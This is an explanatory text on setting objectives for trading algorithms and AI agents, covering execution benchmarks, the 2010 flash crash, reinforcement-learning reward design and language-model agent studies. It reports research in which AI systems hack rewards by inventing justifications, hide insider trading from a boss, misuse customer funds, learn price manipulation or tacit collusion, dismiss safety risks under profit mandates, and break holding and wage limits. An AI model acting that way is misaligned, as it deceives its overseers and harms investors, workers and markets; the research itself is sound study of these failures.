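Clients also tried to sue Schwab, but a federal appeals court ruled that a securities law barred their proposed class action (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Affirms Charles Schwab Robo-Adviser Suit Precluded By SLUSA*, 2023). In another dispute over clients' cash, J.P. Morgan Securities must answer some claims that it paid customers between 0.01 and 0.03 per cent on uninvested cash while market rates rose as high as 5.33 per cent (Bloomberg Law, *JPMorgan Unit Must Defend Lawsuit Over 'Cash Sweep' Program*, 2026).

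## Setting targets for algorithms that execute trades

Once a manager has decided what to hold, someone has to do the buying and selling. A large order is hard to carry out cheaply, because it uses up the best available prices and other traders adjust theirs when they notice it. Traders therefore split it into small pieces, often with an algorithm that decides when to send each one. The algorithm needs a target, usually based on one of these measures:

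- The volume-weighted average price (VWAP) is the total value of all trades in a share over a period, divided by the number of shares traded. A buyer tries to pay no more than this.
- The participation rate is the order's share of all trading. An algorithm with a target of 9 per cent sells 9 shares for every 91 that other people trade.
- Implementation shortfall is the difference between what the order would have cost at the price when the manager made the decision and what it actually cost.

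An investor can choose a target in seconds. Gensler (2010), then chairman of the American futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), described to the Senate how an investor picks settings such as the time period and the maximum share of trading volume from a drop-down menu, then clicks "OK".

### Matching an average that the order has moved

The example pension fund's last instruction was to buy 200,000 shares in a day, near the day's average price. Suppose the shares cost 50.00 when the manager decides to buy. The trader divides the day into five equal parts and buys 40,000 shares in each, while other investors trade 60,000. The fund's buying pushes the average price up to 50.20 in the first part, then to 50.40, 50.60, 50.80 and 51.00 in the next four.

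The fund pays 50.60 on average, and the day's VWAP is also 50.60, so the trader has hit the target. But the fund has paid 120,000 more than the shares cost when it decided to buy, or 1.2 per cent of the order. A more patient trader who spread the order over a week and paid 50.10 could match VWAP just as closely.

A trader can even beat the average by pushing the price up sooner. If the fund buys all 200,000 shares in the first part of the day, again at 50.60, and the price stays at 51.00 afterwards, the day's VWAP is about 50.79. The trader appears to have saved the fund 38,000, although the shortfall is still 120,000. A system that learns from its own results could start doing this without anyone intending it.

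Funds still use VWAP because it removes most of the luck from measuring a trader's performance. If good news lifts a share price by 2 per cent during the morning while a fund is buying, the trader's implementation shortfall increases, but VWAP rises along with the price the fund pays. When daily volatility is 2 per cent, the shortfall on an order spread evenly over a day has a standard deviation of about 1.2 per cent of the order's value from chance alone. A fund would need about 130 similar orders to measure a trader's average cost with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. VWAP is therefore a reasonable way to judge small orders, which barely move the price, but it becomes misleading as orders grow.

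### Trading off speed against risk

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, turned implementation shortfall into an objective function that an algorithm can use to plan an order:

minimise: E(x) + λ × V(x)

Here x is the schedule, a list of how many shares remain unsold at each moment. E is the expected shortfall, V is its variance, and λ sets the weight on risk, as in portfolio selection. Selling quickly costs more because the market has to absorb many shares at once, while selling slowly leaves the fund exposed to price changes for longer.

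Suppose a fund wants to sell 200,000 shares at 50, worth 10 million. Daily price changes have a standard deviation of 1, and selling the whole order evenly over one day lowers the average price received by 0.20. In the simplest version of the model, this effect is proportional to the speed of selling and disappears as soon as selling stops. The table uses λ = 0.000003.

| Time taken, at an even pace | Expected cost | Standard deviation | E + λV |
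|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of a day | 160,000 | 58,000 | 170,000 |
| One day | 40,000 | 115,000 | 80,000 |
| Four days | 10,000 | 231,000 | 170,000 |

Selling over a day is the best of the three. The costs exclude the permanent fall in price that the sale causes, which in this version is nearly the same at any speed.

Almgren and Chriss also show that a trader who dislikes risk should start fast and slow down. In the one-day example, the best schedule sells 64 per cent of the shares in the first half of the day. This raises the expected cost by 12 per cent, to about 45,000, and reduces the variance by 28 per cent.

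The model assumes that liquidity, the ability to trade without moving the price much, returns after each small sale. This is reasonable on an ordinary day but can fail in a crisis. In the example, the best length of time for the sale is proportional to the square root of the temporary price impact and inversely proportional to volatility. If volatility alone doubles, the fund should sell in half a day instead of a full day. But if the price impact of each sale also becomes 100 times larger, it should take five days. An algorithm that updates its estimate of volatility but not its estimate of impact will therefore sell faster when there are fewer buyers.

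Almgren and Chriss acknowledge that any such plan is vulnerable to unexpected events and advise traders to watch for them and react quickly. They most doubt the assumption that temporary impact is proportional to trading speed. A later extension, *Optimal execution with nonlinear cost functions and trading-enhanced risk*, drops that assumption and allows fast trading to make the cost more uncertain.

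Other institutions may be running similar algorithms at the same time. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) models several traders who each plan an order while treating a sudden crash as impossible. Their combined trading can cause a crash if they underestimate by enough how much that trading temporarily moves the price, and the danger may grow with the number of traders.

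### The sell order of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones fell by about 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion of market value (CNNMoney, 2010). CFTC and SEC staff published their report that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The summary reproduced in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) describes a large order with a badly chosen target.

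Worries about European government debt had already unsettled the market. The main contract involved was the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting buy orders for the E-mini had fallen to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a fall. The press identified the company as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not meant to disrupt the markets.

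The company's algorithm was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "but without regard to price or time". It finished in about 20 minutes. The company had earlier combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold little overnight, probably bought many of the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 to reduce their holdings. In those three minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total, largely passing the same positions back and forth. The algorithm's formula counted these trades as volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

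A simple model shows how strong the feedback can become. Suppose other investors trade 9,100 contracts a minute and the algorithm sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's total volume, which includes its own sales. High-frequency traders then resell each of those contracts a certain number of times within the same minute.

| Resales of each contract | Contracts the algorithm ends up selling each minute |
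|---|---|
| 0 | 900 |
| 5 | 1,780 |
| 8 | 4,310 |
| 11 | Keeps rising until the order is finished |

The number of investors willing to keep the contracts is the same in every row. Volume had been a good proxy for liquidity on ordinary days, but here the algorithm's own selling helped make it unreliable. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this was both an extremal and a causal failure.

The price of the E-mini fell about 3 per cent in the four minutes to 2:45, then another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. By then buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, while the algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

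A separate crisis occurred in individual shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had software that stopped trading after a sharp price move, and some withdrew completely. More than 20,000 trades, some at a penny a share, took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

### How far the order caused the crash

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected that the order was too small to explain the crash. It calculated that the order made up 1.3 per cent of the day's volume of 5.7 million contracts, and less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The company that placed the order sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) cites an analysis in which the data firm Nanex likewise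 found that most of the sales came after the low. CME Group had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly, but its figures agree with the official account, in which the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45.

CME Group's percentages compare the order with total volume, though, which high-frequency traders had inflated by trading with one another. A better comparison is with trading by investors who intended to keep their positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45, some of these investors sold more than 80,000 contracts on balance, while others bought only about 50,000. The algorithm sold 35,000 contracts, which was over 40 per cent of the selling and more than the gap of about 30,000 between sales and purchases.

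The algorithm sold about 2,600 contracts a minute while the price was falling and about 7,000 a minute while it recovered after the pause. This is hard to explain if the order alone drove the price. Its effect evidently depended on how many buyers were present.

Later research also points to several causes. In his slides *The Flash Crash*, the economist Andrei Kirilenko concludes from records of individual traders' activity that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, since they traded much as they had on the previous three days. He finds a large, short-lived imbalance between longer-term sellers and buyers, which other traders absorbed only at a much lower price. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in an article also titled *The Flash Crash*, offer what they call suggestive evidence that a breakdown in trading between markets made the crash worse. Normally, traders who buy futures from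 a large seller sell the matching shares elsewhere, which spreads the selling pressure across markets. When they stopped, the seller had to rely on buyers in one market, at great cost.

Simulations let researchers remove one cause at a time. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) cites simulations in which a smaller order or fewer high-frequency traders greatly reduced the fall. These simulations depend on assumptions about how traders behave, but they fit the records from the day. The order was probably a major cause of the crash, which would have been much milder in a calmer market or if the company had sold over five hours, as it had before.

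### Limits on price, limits on speed and pauses

The simplest fix is to stop an order when the price has fallen by a set amount, but that limit is hard to choose. In a market with a daily volatility of 2 per cent and no overall trend, the price will fall at least 1 per cent below its starting point on about 60 per cent of days, so a 1 per cent limit would interrupt most orders that take all day. A 5 per cent limit would interrupt them on only about 1 per cent of days, but on 6 May it would have stopped the order only late in the decline. Stopping an order also leaves the fund exposed. If the company had stopped halfway and prices had fallen another 3 per cent, it would have lost about $60 million on the half it had not hedged.

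A cap on trading speed limits the feedback more directly, if the cap doesn't rise with volume. Capped at 1,000 contracts a minute, the algorithm would have sold about 13,000 contracts by 2:45 instead of 35,000. In the simulations of *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018), a distressed investor sells up to a fixed percentage of the previous minute's volume. Lowering the percentage or leaving more time between orders made a crash less likely, and for any given interval, crashes almost never happened below a certain percentage.

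A cap is a disadvantage when volume is high because there are plenty of real buyers. At 1,000 contracts a minute, the company would have needed 75 minutes to finish, which roughly doubles the standard deviation of its costs compared with finishing in 20. The added uncertainty is usually worth accepting for a hedge as large as $4.1 billion, but less so for a fund that must raise cash the same afternoon.

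A pause in trading gives buyers time to return. A short pause does little harm, because a price with a daily volatility of 2 per cent typically moves only about 0.03 per cent in five seconds. The E-mini's price recovered right after its five-second pause, which is encouraging, although it may have recovered because it had fallen far enough to attract buyers. In 2010 the SEC also approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent within the previous five minutes. A longer pause is more of a nuisance when real news has moved the price, because investors who urgently need to trade have to wait.

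CME Group urged regulators to require pauses and uniform price limits across markets. Coordination matters because a pause by the exchange holds back sellers as well as buyers, whereas a firm that pauses alone can do harm. On 6 May, the firms whose software stopped trading protected themselves but left fewer buyers for the sell orders that investors kept sending.

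## Writing rewards for trading systems that learn

The algorithm that sold futures on 6 May 2010 followed a rule that people had written. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes only a reward function, and the system finds its own rule. At each step the system, called an agent, observes a state, such as recent prices and its own holdings. It chooses an action, such as an order, and receives a reward. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from each action in each state and updates it after every step:

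new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + ρ × highest Q in the next state)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and the discount factor ρ sets how much later rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes picks one at random to find out whether another is better.

### Profit, risk penalties and the Sharpe ratio

The simplest reward is profit, meaning the change in the value of the agent's cash and holdings. An agent that maximises expected profit ignores risk, so it makes any favourable bet as large as its limits allow. The designer can subtract a risk penalty, such as a multiple of the squared return, but then has to choose the multiple.

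Around 2000, John Moody and Matthew Saffell trained trading systems to maximise the Sharpe ratio. That ratio describes a whole record, while an agent needs a reward at every step. Their differential Sharpe ratio measures how much the latest return, R, changes a running Sharpe ratio:

D = [B × (R − A) − ½ × A × (R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

A is a running average of past returns and B is a running average of their squares. The table compares two hypothetical agents whose daily returns each have a standard deviation of 1 per cent. One agent's returns have averaged 0.1 per cent and the other's have averaged −0.1 per cent.

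| Today's return | Reward after a good record | Reward after a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| +20% | 0.1 | 40.3 |
| +5% | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| −5% | −6.4 | −3.7 |

After a good record, the agent gets almost no reward for a gain of 20 per cent, because the gain raises volatility so much. After a bad record, volatility increases the reward instead of reducing it. An even chance of gaining or losing 5 per cent then has an average reward of 1.3, so the agent does better by taking that bet than by staying out of the market. Goetzmann and colleagues found the same incentive for human managers whose average return is negative.

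### A market maker that learns to speculate

A market maker continually offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. It earns the difference, called the spread, when both offers find takers. If only one does, the market maker is left with an inventory, which gains or loses value as the price moves. Its profit over a short interval is therefore:

profit = gains from the spread + inventory × change in price

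Suppose a market-making agent buys 1,000 shares at 9.99 and sells them at 10.01, which earns 20. If it holds 10,000 shares and the price moves by 0.05, it gains or loses 500. Gains and losses on inventory can be much larger than earnings from the spread, so an agent that maximises profit can learn to bet on prices instead of making a market.

Spooner and Savani (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, tested two ways of damping the inventory term. Symmetric damping shrinks gains and losses on inventory by the same fraction, η. Asymmetric damping shrinks only the gains:

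reward = profit − max(0, η × inventory × change in price)

With η set to 0.6, the table shows the effect on an agent that holds 10,000 shares when the price has a 60 per cent chance of rising by 0.05 and a 40 per cent chance of falling by the same amount.

| Reward | If the price rises | If the price falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw profit | 500 | −500 | 100 |
| Symmetric damping | 200 | −200 | 40 |
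| Asymmetric damping | 200 | −500 | −80 |

Only asymmetric damping makes the bet unattractive. Under it, the chance of a rise must exceed 71 per cent for holding the shares to have a positive expected reward.

Spooner and Savani trained their agents on reconstructed order books for ten European shares from 2010, then tested them on 40 later days. On HSBC shares, the agent that maximised raw profit lost an average of 12 a day with a standard deviation of 155, in units of 10,000 times the average spread. With asymmetric damping, the average was a gain of 14 with a standard deviation of 11. Asymmetric damping made daily results steadier on all ten shares but raised the average profit on only five. Symmetric damping made results more variable on nine of the ten, probably because it also damped the losses that would have discouraged large inventories.

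Asymmetric damping was an influential early design. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) describes later work that extended risk-averse rewards to several assets at once. Recent designs usually penalise inventory directly. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) combines damped profit with a bonus for trading at good prices and a penalty that rises steeply with inventory. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several rewards over 150 trading sessions. A reward with an adjustable inventory term earned the most at one setting, asymmetric damping came second, and rewarding raw profit did much worse. But asymmetric damping controlled inventory poorly in this test, so its success in the 2018 experiments may not carry over to other markets.

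The reward in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is simpler:

reward = cash received + change in the value of the inventory − γ × size of the inventory

This reward counts price changes in full at every step. Counting them only when the agent sells would give the same total profit, but the agent would find it harder to learn which decision earned the money. Only the penalty γ discourages speculation. In the example above, holding 10,000 shares earns an average of 100 per step, so γ must exceed 0.01 per share. If price moves double, γ must exceed 0.02. Asymmetric damping would still discourage the bet, because it scales with the price moves. A designer who sets γ in a calm market therefore has to check that it is still large enough when the market becomes volatile.

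### Training a language model on market returns

Profit is also an unreliable reward for a system that chooses shares, because a lucky guess can earn the same return as a good analysis. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba.

Each day, the model received a summary of financial news, market data and commentary, and an instruction to think like one of 15 kinds of investor, such as a dividend specialist. It wrote out its reasoning and chose shares. The market reward, r, was the return on those shares over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return on the CSI 300 index of Chinese shares. The model gave eight answers to each prompt, and training made the answers with higher rewards more likely.

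Sun and colleagues also used a second language model as a judge of the reasoning. It checked whether the news supported the reasoning, whether the choice followed from the reasoning, and whether the news supported the choice. The average of these three marks is a score, s, between 0 and 1. They tried two ways of adding it to the reward:

- The fixed reward is r + 2s, so good reasoning earns the same bonus whatever the market does.
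- The dynamic reward is r × (0.5 + s) after a gain and r × (2 − s) after a loss.

The dynamic reward needs separate formulas for gains and losses, as a market reward of 4 or −4 shows.

| Reward | Gain, good reasoning | Gain, unfounded reasoning | Loss, good reasoning | Loss, unfounded reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market only | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Simple product, r × s | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | −2 | −4 |
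| Dynamic | 6 | 2 | −4 | −8 |

Under the simple product, a model can avoid the penalty for a loss by reasoning badly. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with this reward, its reasoning score averaged 0.71 on profitable choices and 0.58 on losing ones. Under the dynamic reward, the score on losing choices was 0.97.

They trained the models on Chinese news from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested them on July to October 2025. They also tested them on American shares, without further training. The table gives total returns over the four months, with standard deviations where available. Each trained model's figures are averages over five training runs.

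| | Chinese return | Chinese reasoning score | US return | US reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share index | 17.9% | – | 10.4% | – |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 32.6% ± 2.6 | 0.90 | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 0.77 |
| Market only | 37.6% ± 1.8 | 0.44 | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Fixed reward | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 0.96 | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 0.76 |
| Dynamic reward | 37.8% ± 1.7 | 0.97 | 15.3% ± 4.3 | 0.78 |

Training on market returns alone raised the Chinese return by 5 points but halved the reasoning score and lowered the US return by more than 4 points. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, and conclude that the model learned which Chinese shares had recently done well and invented reasons for choosing them. The fall in the reasoning score is good evidence that the explanations got worse, because this model had never trained on that score.

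The evidence for the repair is weaker. The dynamic reward produced a US return 2.7 points higher than market-only training, but the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so it could easily be chance. The return was also below the untrained model's. The fixed-reward result fits poorly with the theory that better reasoning helps a model in a new market, since that model nearly matched the untrained model's US reasoning score but had the lowest US return of all. Both repaired models had also trained on the reasoning score, so their high scores might partly reflect learning what the judge rates highly. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might reveal ways around the judge.

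The variation between training runs also doesn't measure how much the results depended on luck in the period covered. Four months contain only about eight separate ten-day periods, and share prices rose strongly in both countries during that time.

The market reward did not account for risk, and neither repair corrected this. In both countries, the index had a higher Sharpe ratio than any version of Qwen3-8B. In China, the largest fall in value was 12 per cent under the dynamic reward, compared with 4 per cent for the index. The dynamic reward also multiplies a gain by 1.5 when the judge approves of the reasoning, so a lucky choice with a convincing explanation gets more credit than under market-only training.

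### Inferring the reward from past decisions

A designer can infer a reward from an experienced manager's decisions instead of writing one, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Matthew Dixon and Igor Halperin applied it to retirement planning in *G-Learner and GIRL* (2020). Their G-Learner program finds the best investment decisions for a given reward, and their GIRL program infers the reward from decisions.

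"G-Learner and GIRL" tested GIRL on the decisions of a G-Learner whose reward was already known, and GIRL recovered the right values. The paper warns that a lot of noise in the data could make this very difficult. The G-Learner was also an artificial investor maximising a reward of the kind GIRL assumed. Human managers make mistakes, which GIRL could treat as preferences.

Suppose a manager holds 78 per cent of a portfolio in shares with a volatility of 16 per cent. If shares can be expected to return 4 per cent more than cash, the formula behind the risk questionnaires implies a risk weight, λ, of 2. But a manager with a λ of 3 who wrongly expects shares to return 6 per cent more than cash would choose the same holding. A system that infers a λ of 2 will keep 78 per cent in shares, although this manager would want only 52 per cent with the correct forecast.

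The designer can't tell from the decisions alone which explanation is correct, because many combinations of beliefs and preferences produce the same portfolio. The designer would need other evidence, such as the manager's written forecasts.

Even if inverse reinforcement learning worked perfectly, it would recover the manager's objective, which may differ from the beneficiaries'. If a manager stays close to an index to protect their job, the inferred reward will favor staying close to the index. The method is therefore better for studying what a manager seems to be pursuing than for choosing what a new system should pursue.

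### Profit-seeking agents that manipulate prices

Spooner and Savani's agents could not have learned to manipulate the market, because they traded against recorded prices that did not react to their orders. In a simulation where prices do react, a reward for profit can lead an agent to manipulate them even if no one intended it.

One target is a reference price, or benchmark, a published figure that determines what other contracts pay and is often an average of recent trades. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman note in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* that the data behind such figures often come from parties with a reason to distort them. For example, a trader might own a contract that pays 1 million for every 1.00 rise in a reference price. The trader buys 50,000 shares and overpays by 0.20 each, which costs 10,000. If this raises the reference price by 0.10, the contract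 pays an extra 100,000.

Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a market in which most traders followed simple, partly random rules. Some manipulators followed similar rules, while others learned their strategies through deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. Manipulators earned less from trading but much more from a contract tied to the benchmark price. The traders' combined gains from the market fell, but their total gains rose once the manipulator's profit from the contract was included. A regulator that looked only at this total would have thought manipulation was beneficial, because the total left out the people on the other side of the contract.

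Spoofing is another form of manipulation, in which a trader places orders without intending them to be filled, to mislead others about supply or demand. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) cites a 2022 simulation by Byrd in which a sufficiently capable agent could discover spoofing just by maximising profit. Other traders in the simulated market took account of waiting orders, so false orders could influence them.

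An agent may also exploit a flaw in the simulator. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) show that profitable manipulation is possible in a version of the Almgren–Chriss model where the lasting effect of a trade on the price is not proportional to its size. For example, if the effect equals the square root of the trade's size, buying nine lots one at a time raises the price by 1 each time, so the lots cost a total of 45 more than they would have at the starting price. Selling all nine at once lowers the price by only 3, from 9 to 6 above the start, and brings in 54 more than the starting price would, so the agent makes 9 without knowing anything about the asset.

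If real prices behave like this, the agent has learned to manipulate them; otherwise, it has learned a strategy that will lose money. Its reward in the simulation is the same either way, so the designer has to examine the trades. The simulated markets leave out much of what restrains real manipulators. For example, the ordinary traders in Shearer and Rauterberg's study followed fixed rules, whereas real traders can change their behaviour after losing money. These studies are therefore good evidence that a profit reward doesn't rule out manipulation, but not of how often a real system would learn it.

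### Learning to hold back

Agents can also learn to compete less with one another. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators who know what an asset is worth before anyone else. Each speculator gains by trading on this knowledge, but its orders move the price and reduce everyone's profit.

Suppose an asset is worth 12 more than its current price, and each unit that two speculators buy raises the price by 1.

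| | First buys | Second buys | First's profit | Second's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| Only the second holds back | 4.5 | 3 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

Both earn more by holding back, but each could gain in the short run by buying more. Human traders might need an agreement to hold back.

Dou and colleagues had two Q-learning agents trade, each rewarded only for its own profit. A new asset appeared in each period. The agents could see its value and the previous asset's value and price, but could not communicate. Other traders bought and sold at random, long-term investors responded only to the price, and a market maker adjusted prices using past data. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run only when neither agent's strategy had changed for a million periods.

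With little random trading and many long-term investors, the agents' profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level, about three-quarters of the way to what a perfect cartel would have earned. Each agent had learned to hold back as long as the last price suggested that the other had done the same. When the researchers disturbed the price slightly, the agents kept holding back. After a larger disturbance, both traded aggressively for a period or two before holding back again. When the researchers hid the last price from the agents, the extra profit disappeared, which is strong evidence that the agents were using that price to coordinate.

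When there was a lot of random trading, prices revealed too little for this to work, but profits were still above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a learning error they call "artificial stupidity". Suppose an agent places a large buy order just as random traders are also buying, and makes a big loss. Its Q for large orders falls sharply, so it rarely tries them again and the estimate stays too low. After a lucky gain, it keeps placing large orders until the estimate becomes realistic. Bad luck causes the biggest losses on large orders, so both agents end up trading cautiously. Hiding the last price would not help, because the agents already ignore it.

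In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the researchers say there was none. His objection to the word is fair, especially for agents that hold back by mistake, but the other traders lose money either way. In the experiment with little random trading, each agent earned about 54 on average and the long-term investors lost about 108, of which roughly 10 came from the agents' failure to compete. Dou and colleagues say these investors could include institutions that hold assets to maturity, so a pension fund could be paying for such profits.

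It is much less certain that this would happen in a real market. The runs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which would be between 3 and 8,500 years at one trade a second during American market hours. Firms could train their agents in simulations first, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do, but two firms' agents would then have learned separately, in different simulations. The main experiments also had only two speculators, who used the same method and knew the asset's exact value. With little random trading, coordination weakened as the number of speculators rose from four to nine, and a real market may have many more.

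## Giving instructions to language-model agents

Sun and colleagues trained their language model on a numerical reward, but a fund that buys access to a finished model usually gives it written instructions instead. Its staff put these in a system prompt, which the model receives before each task. They also connect the model to software tools that can look up prices or place orders. Developers call a model that acts through such tools an agent.

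The objective may now be a phrase such as "maximise profit", followed by some rules. The phrase leaves out the period, the acceptable risk and who should benefit. An optimiser can't produce a portfolio without a value for λ, but a language model can. The model fills the gaps with tendencies from its training, in which its developer rewarded some kinds of answer and discouraged others. The fund has written only part of the objective that the agent follows, and it can't inspect the rest.

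Rules in a prompt also work differently from constraints in an optimiser. Suppose a fund may hold at most 20 per cent of its money in a share with an expected return of 15 per cent, and everything else is expected to return 5 per cent. The highest expected return within the limit is 7 per cent. An optimiser asked for 8 per cent will report that no solution exists. A language model may instead propose holding 30 per cent in the share, which meets the target but breaks the limit.

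### Early tests with simulated managers

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and two co-authors had OpenAI's GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated stock market. The model received an insider tip, traded on it and then hid this from its fictional boss, although nobody had told it to lie. How often it made the trade depended heavily on the wording of its instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging such trades.

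*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the model was continuing a story the researchers had supplied, so the experiment doesn't establish that it had formed its own aim to deceive. The objection is fair as to the model's motives, but it matters less to a fund, because an agent that can place real orders could break the law by continuing the same story.

Researchers at the Bank of Italy ran a similar test in *Chat Bankman-Fried?* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2025), based on the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They gave twelve models the role of chief executive of a struggling financial firm that could save itself by misusing customers' money. The models differed widely in how often they misused it. The researchers found that risk aversion, expected profit and regulation changed the models' behaviour in the directions economic theory predicts,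 though by different amounts. Less intuitively, the models took more risk when governance structures were in place, although they understood the implications of embezzlement, according to Central Banking's *‘Chat Bankman-Fried’ has poor grasp of governance*.

### How a profit mandate changes judgements of risk

Both tests gave the model an obvious opportunity to break the law. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (Eric So, 2026) studied a more ordinary situation. The models played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products, reporting to the finance chief and the board. Each model read one document that contained a possible warning sign and an expert's reassuring explanation. In one example, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the company required a report to the board only when the number reached five.

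So compared three versions of the system prompt:

- The baseline prompt gave the role and the company's policies, but no objective.
- The profit mandate added that the primary objective was to maximise the company's profitability. It also told the model to avoid both escalating routine matters and missing material risks.
- The balanced mandate added the costs of each mistake.

He tested eight models from eight companies on three documents, 50 times for each version of the prompt, for a total of 3,600 trials. A panel of three language models classified each answer by majority vote as flagging the risk, dismissing it or taking no clear position.

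The profit mandate raised the share of answers that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. The reported odds ratio implies a rise from roughly 18 to 24 per cent. The share that recommended telling the board fell by 13.9 points, from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent. The balanced mandate raised the first share by 5.4 points and lowered the second by 8.4.

The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99 per cent of their written reasoning, with or without a mandate, but they used financial arguments differently under the profit mandate. Without a mandate, they used such arguments to support escalation in 56 per cent of their reasoning and to dismiss the risk in 24 per cent. Under the profit mandate, the figures were 46 and 36 per cent.

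A company can maximise profit without ignoring hazards. If a review costs 10,000 and a missed hazard costs 1 million, the review saves money on average whenever the chance of a hazard is above 1 per cent. The documents contained no such figures, and the profit mandate made the models more likely to treat the option with the lower immediate cost as the more profitable one.

The average effect of 6.8 points describes few of the models well. The mandate raised the dismissal rate by about 21 points for OpenAI's o4-mini, more than 15 for xAI's Grok 3 Mini and 12 for DeepSeek-R1. Those three models account for at least 6 of the 6.8 points. The rate barely changed for models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. A fund therefore can't use the average to predict what its own model will do.

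Further trials with four of the models tested whether profit itself was responsible. These trials removed the advice about escalation and varied only the objective.

| Objective | Change in dismissals, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 |
| Use sound business judgement | +7.2 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 |
| Serve stakeholders | +6.4 |
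| Use reasonable diligence | +6.1 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the differences among the first seven could easily be due to chance. Adding safety to the profit objective did not clearly help, and even the mild request for sound business judgement had a similar effect. The problem seems broader than the word "profit", so a fund can't count on gentler wording to avoid it.

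So argues that the models were not simply following instructions, because an equally forceful safety objective had no effect. This argument is weaker than the results themselves. If the models already treated safety as their main concern when given no objective, telling them to do so would change little. The documents were also deliberately ambiguous, so a dismissal was not necessarily wrong. When the danger was clear-cut, every model recommended escalation, whatever its mandate.

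In a follow-up with a document from investment management, the profit mandate raised dismissals from 66.7 to 76.7 per cent. With only 120 trials per prompt, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. The combined increase across five industries was 12 points, which makes a real effect in investment management more likely. Still, the 10-point figure is too uncertain for a fund to rely on.

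### Targets that conflict with limits

An agent with a numerical target faces a more direct conflict when pursuing the target brings it closer to a fixed limit. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) presents 828 test cases in five economic scenarios: managing a portfolio, making a market, giving financial advice and credit, setting wages, and pricing on an online platform. The agents acted through software tools, so the researchers could check the actual trade or wage instead of relying on the agent's description of it.

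They put pressure on eight models in three settings:

- In setting I, the agent has a performance target, but nobody asks it to break a rule.
- In setting II, the user explicitly asks for something that breaks the rule.
- In setting III, the user's request is legitimate, but someone else, such as a manager or client, presses the agent to break the rule.

The table gives the percentage of the agents' actions that broke two of the rules: a limit on the size of a single holding and the legal minimum wage.

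| Model | Holding, I | Holding, II | Holding, III | Wage, I | Wage, II | Wage, III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 55 | 0 | 38 | 3 | 100 | 19 |
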